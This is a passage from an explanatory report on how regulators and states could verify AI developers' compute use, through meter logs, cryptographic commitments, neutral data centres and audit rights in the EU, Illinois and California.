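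To reduce the information inspectors take away, Baker and colleagues would let them read the meters' logs only on site, under the owner's supervision, as the IAEA does with its own equipment. The owner could also open a random sample of the meters to make sure they record nothing else. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing what users send to a model for later checks adds about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of processing it, although users may object to the storage.

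*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. As the developer's hardware runs, it would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short codes, like Shavit's hashes, that tie the developer to specific data without revealing it. The developer would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where a program would check that it matches the codes, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

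Commitments could also make relabelling harder, though this goes beyond what Harack and colleagues propose. A developer could commit to a heading for each job before it starts. If a job is labelled "research" in March and its output turns up in a model's training data in May, the auditor can ask the developer about the dated record. The explanation may be innocent, since research sometimes turns out to be useful. Under the EU rules, the developer would then have to add the compute to its count, and the auditor could use the record to check whether it did.

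Some of the technology already exists. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants could inspect the code, then run it on private data from more than one organisation without showing each other the data. Harack argues that companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today for commercial models by relying on security features in recent AI chips, though he doesn't think those features would withstand a determined attack by a major power. The participants didn't reconcile a compute account, so the demonstration is stronger evidence that outsiders can test private data than that they can verify a total.

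Other pieces are less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, as raw evidence for later checks. It does not address undeclared chips. Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce devices of this kind, which sit outside the chips, in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take years to design and more years to reach enough data centres.

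They concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computing, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful, provided people build the missing tools and attack them to find weaknesses. A national regulator should find it easier to check a company than rival states would find it to check each other, because the regulator can demand documents and question staff under threat of punishment.

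### Who may check?

In the European Union, the AI Office can request a developer's detailed compute records. But the developer produces those records itself, and the main ones cover a single model. To reconcile the reported compute with the company's chips, the Commission would need figures for the company's other work. The AI Act also allows the Commission to evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, but testing what a model can do doesn't show how much compute went into it.

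Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers from 2028, but an audit of safety measures doesn't necessarily cover the compute count. An auditor could confirm that a developer tested its model and protected it from theft without asking how many chips were used to train it. The audit would cover compute only if the auditor had a duty to test the count and a right to see the records behind it. Where a compute threshold determines who is audited, a developer that understates its total may also avoid the audit that could correct it.

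California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry can show who is willing to do the work and help exclude people who shouldn't do it, but it doesn't by itself give anyone access to a company's compute records. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't give outsiders a legal right to those records either.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to admit outside evaluators. Evaluators working inside a company could learn more about its use of compute than readers of a yearly report, because they could compare the report's headings with what teams are doing. But testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't require this information, so the pledges would help verify compute reports only if the companies also gave evaluators logs showing which project used which chips and let them ask staff what each job was for.
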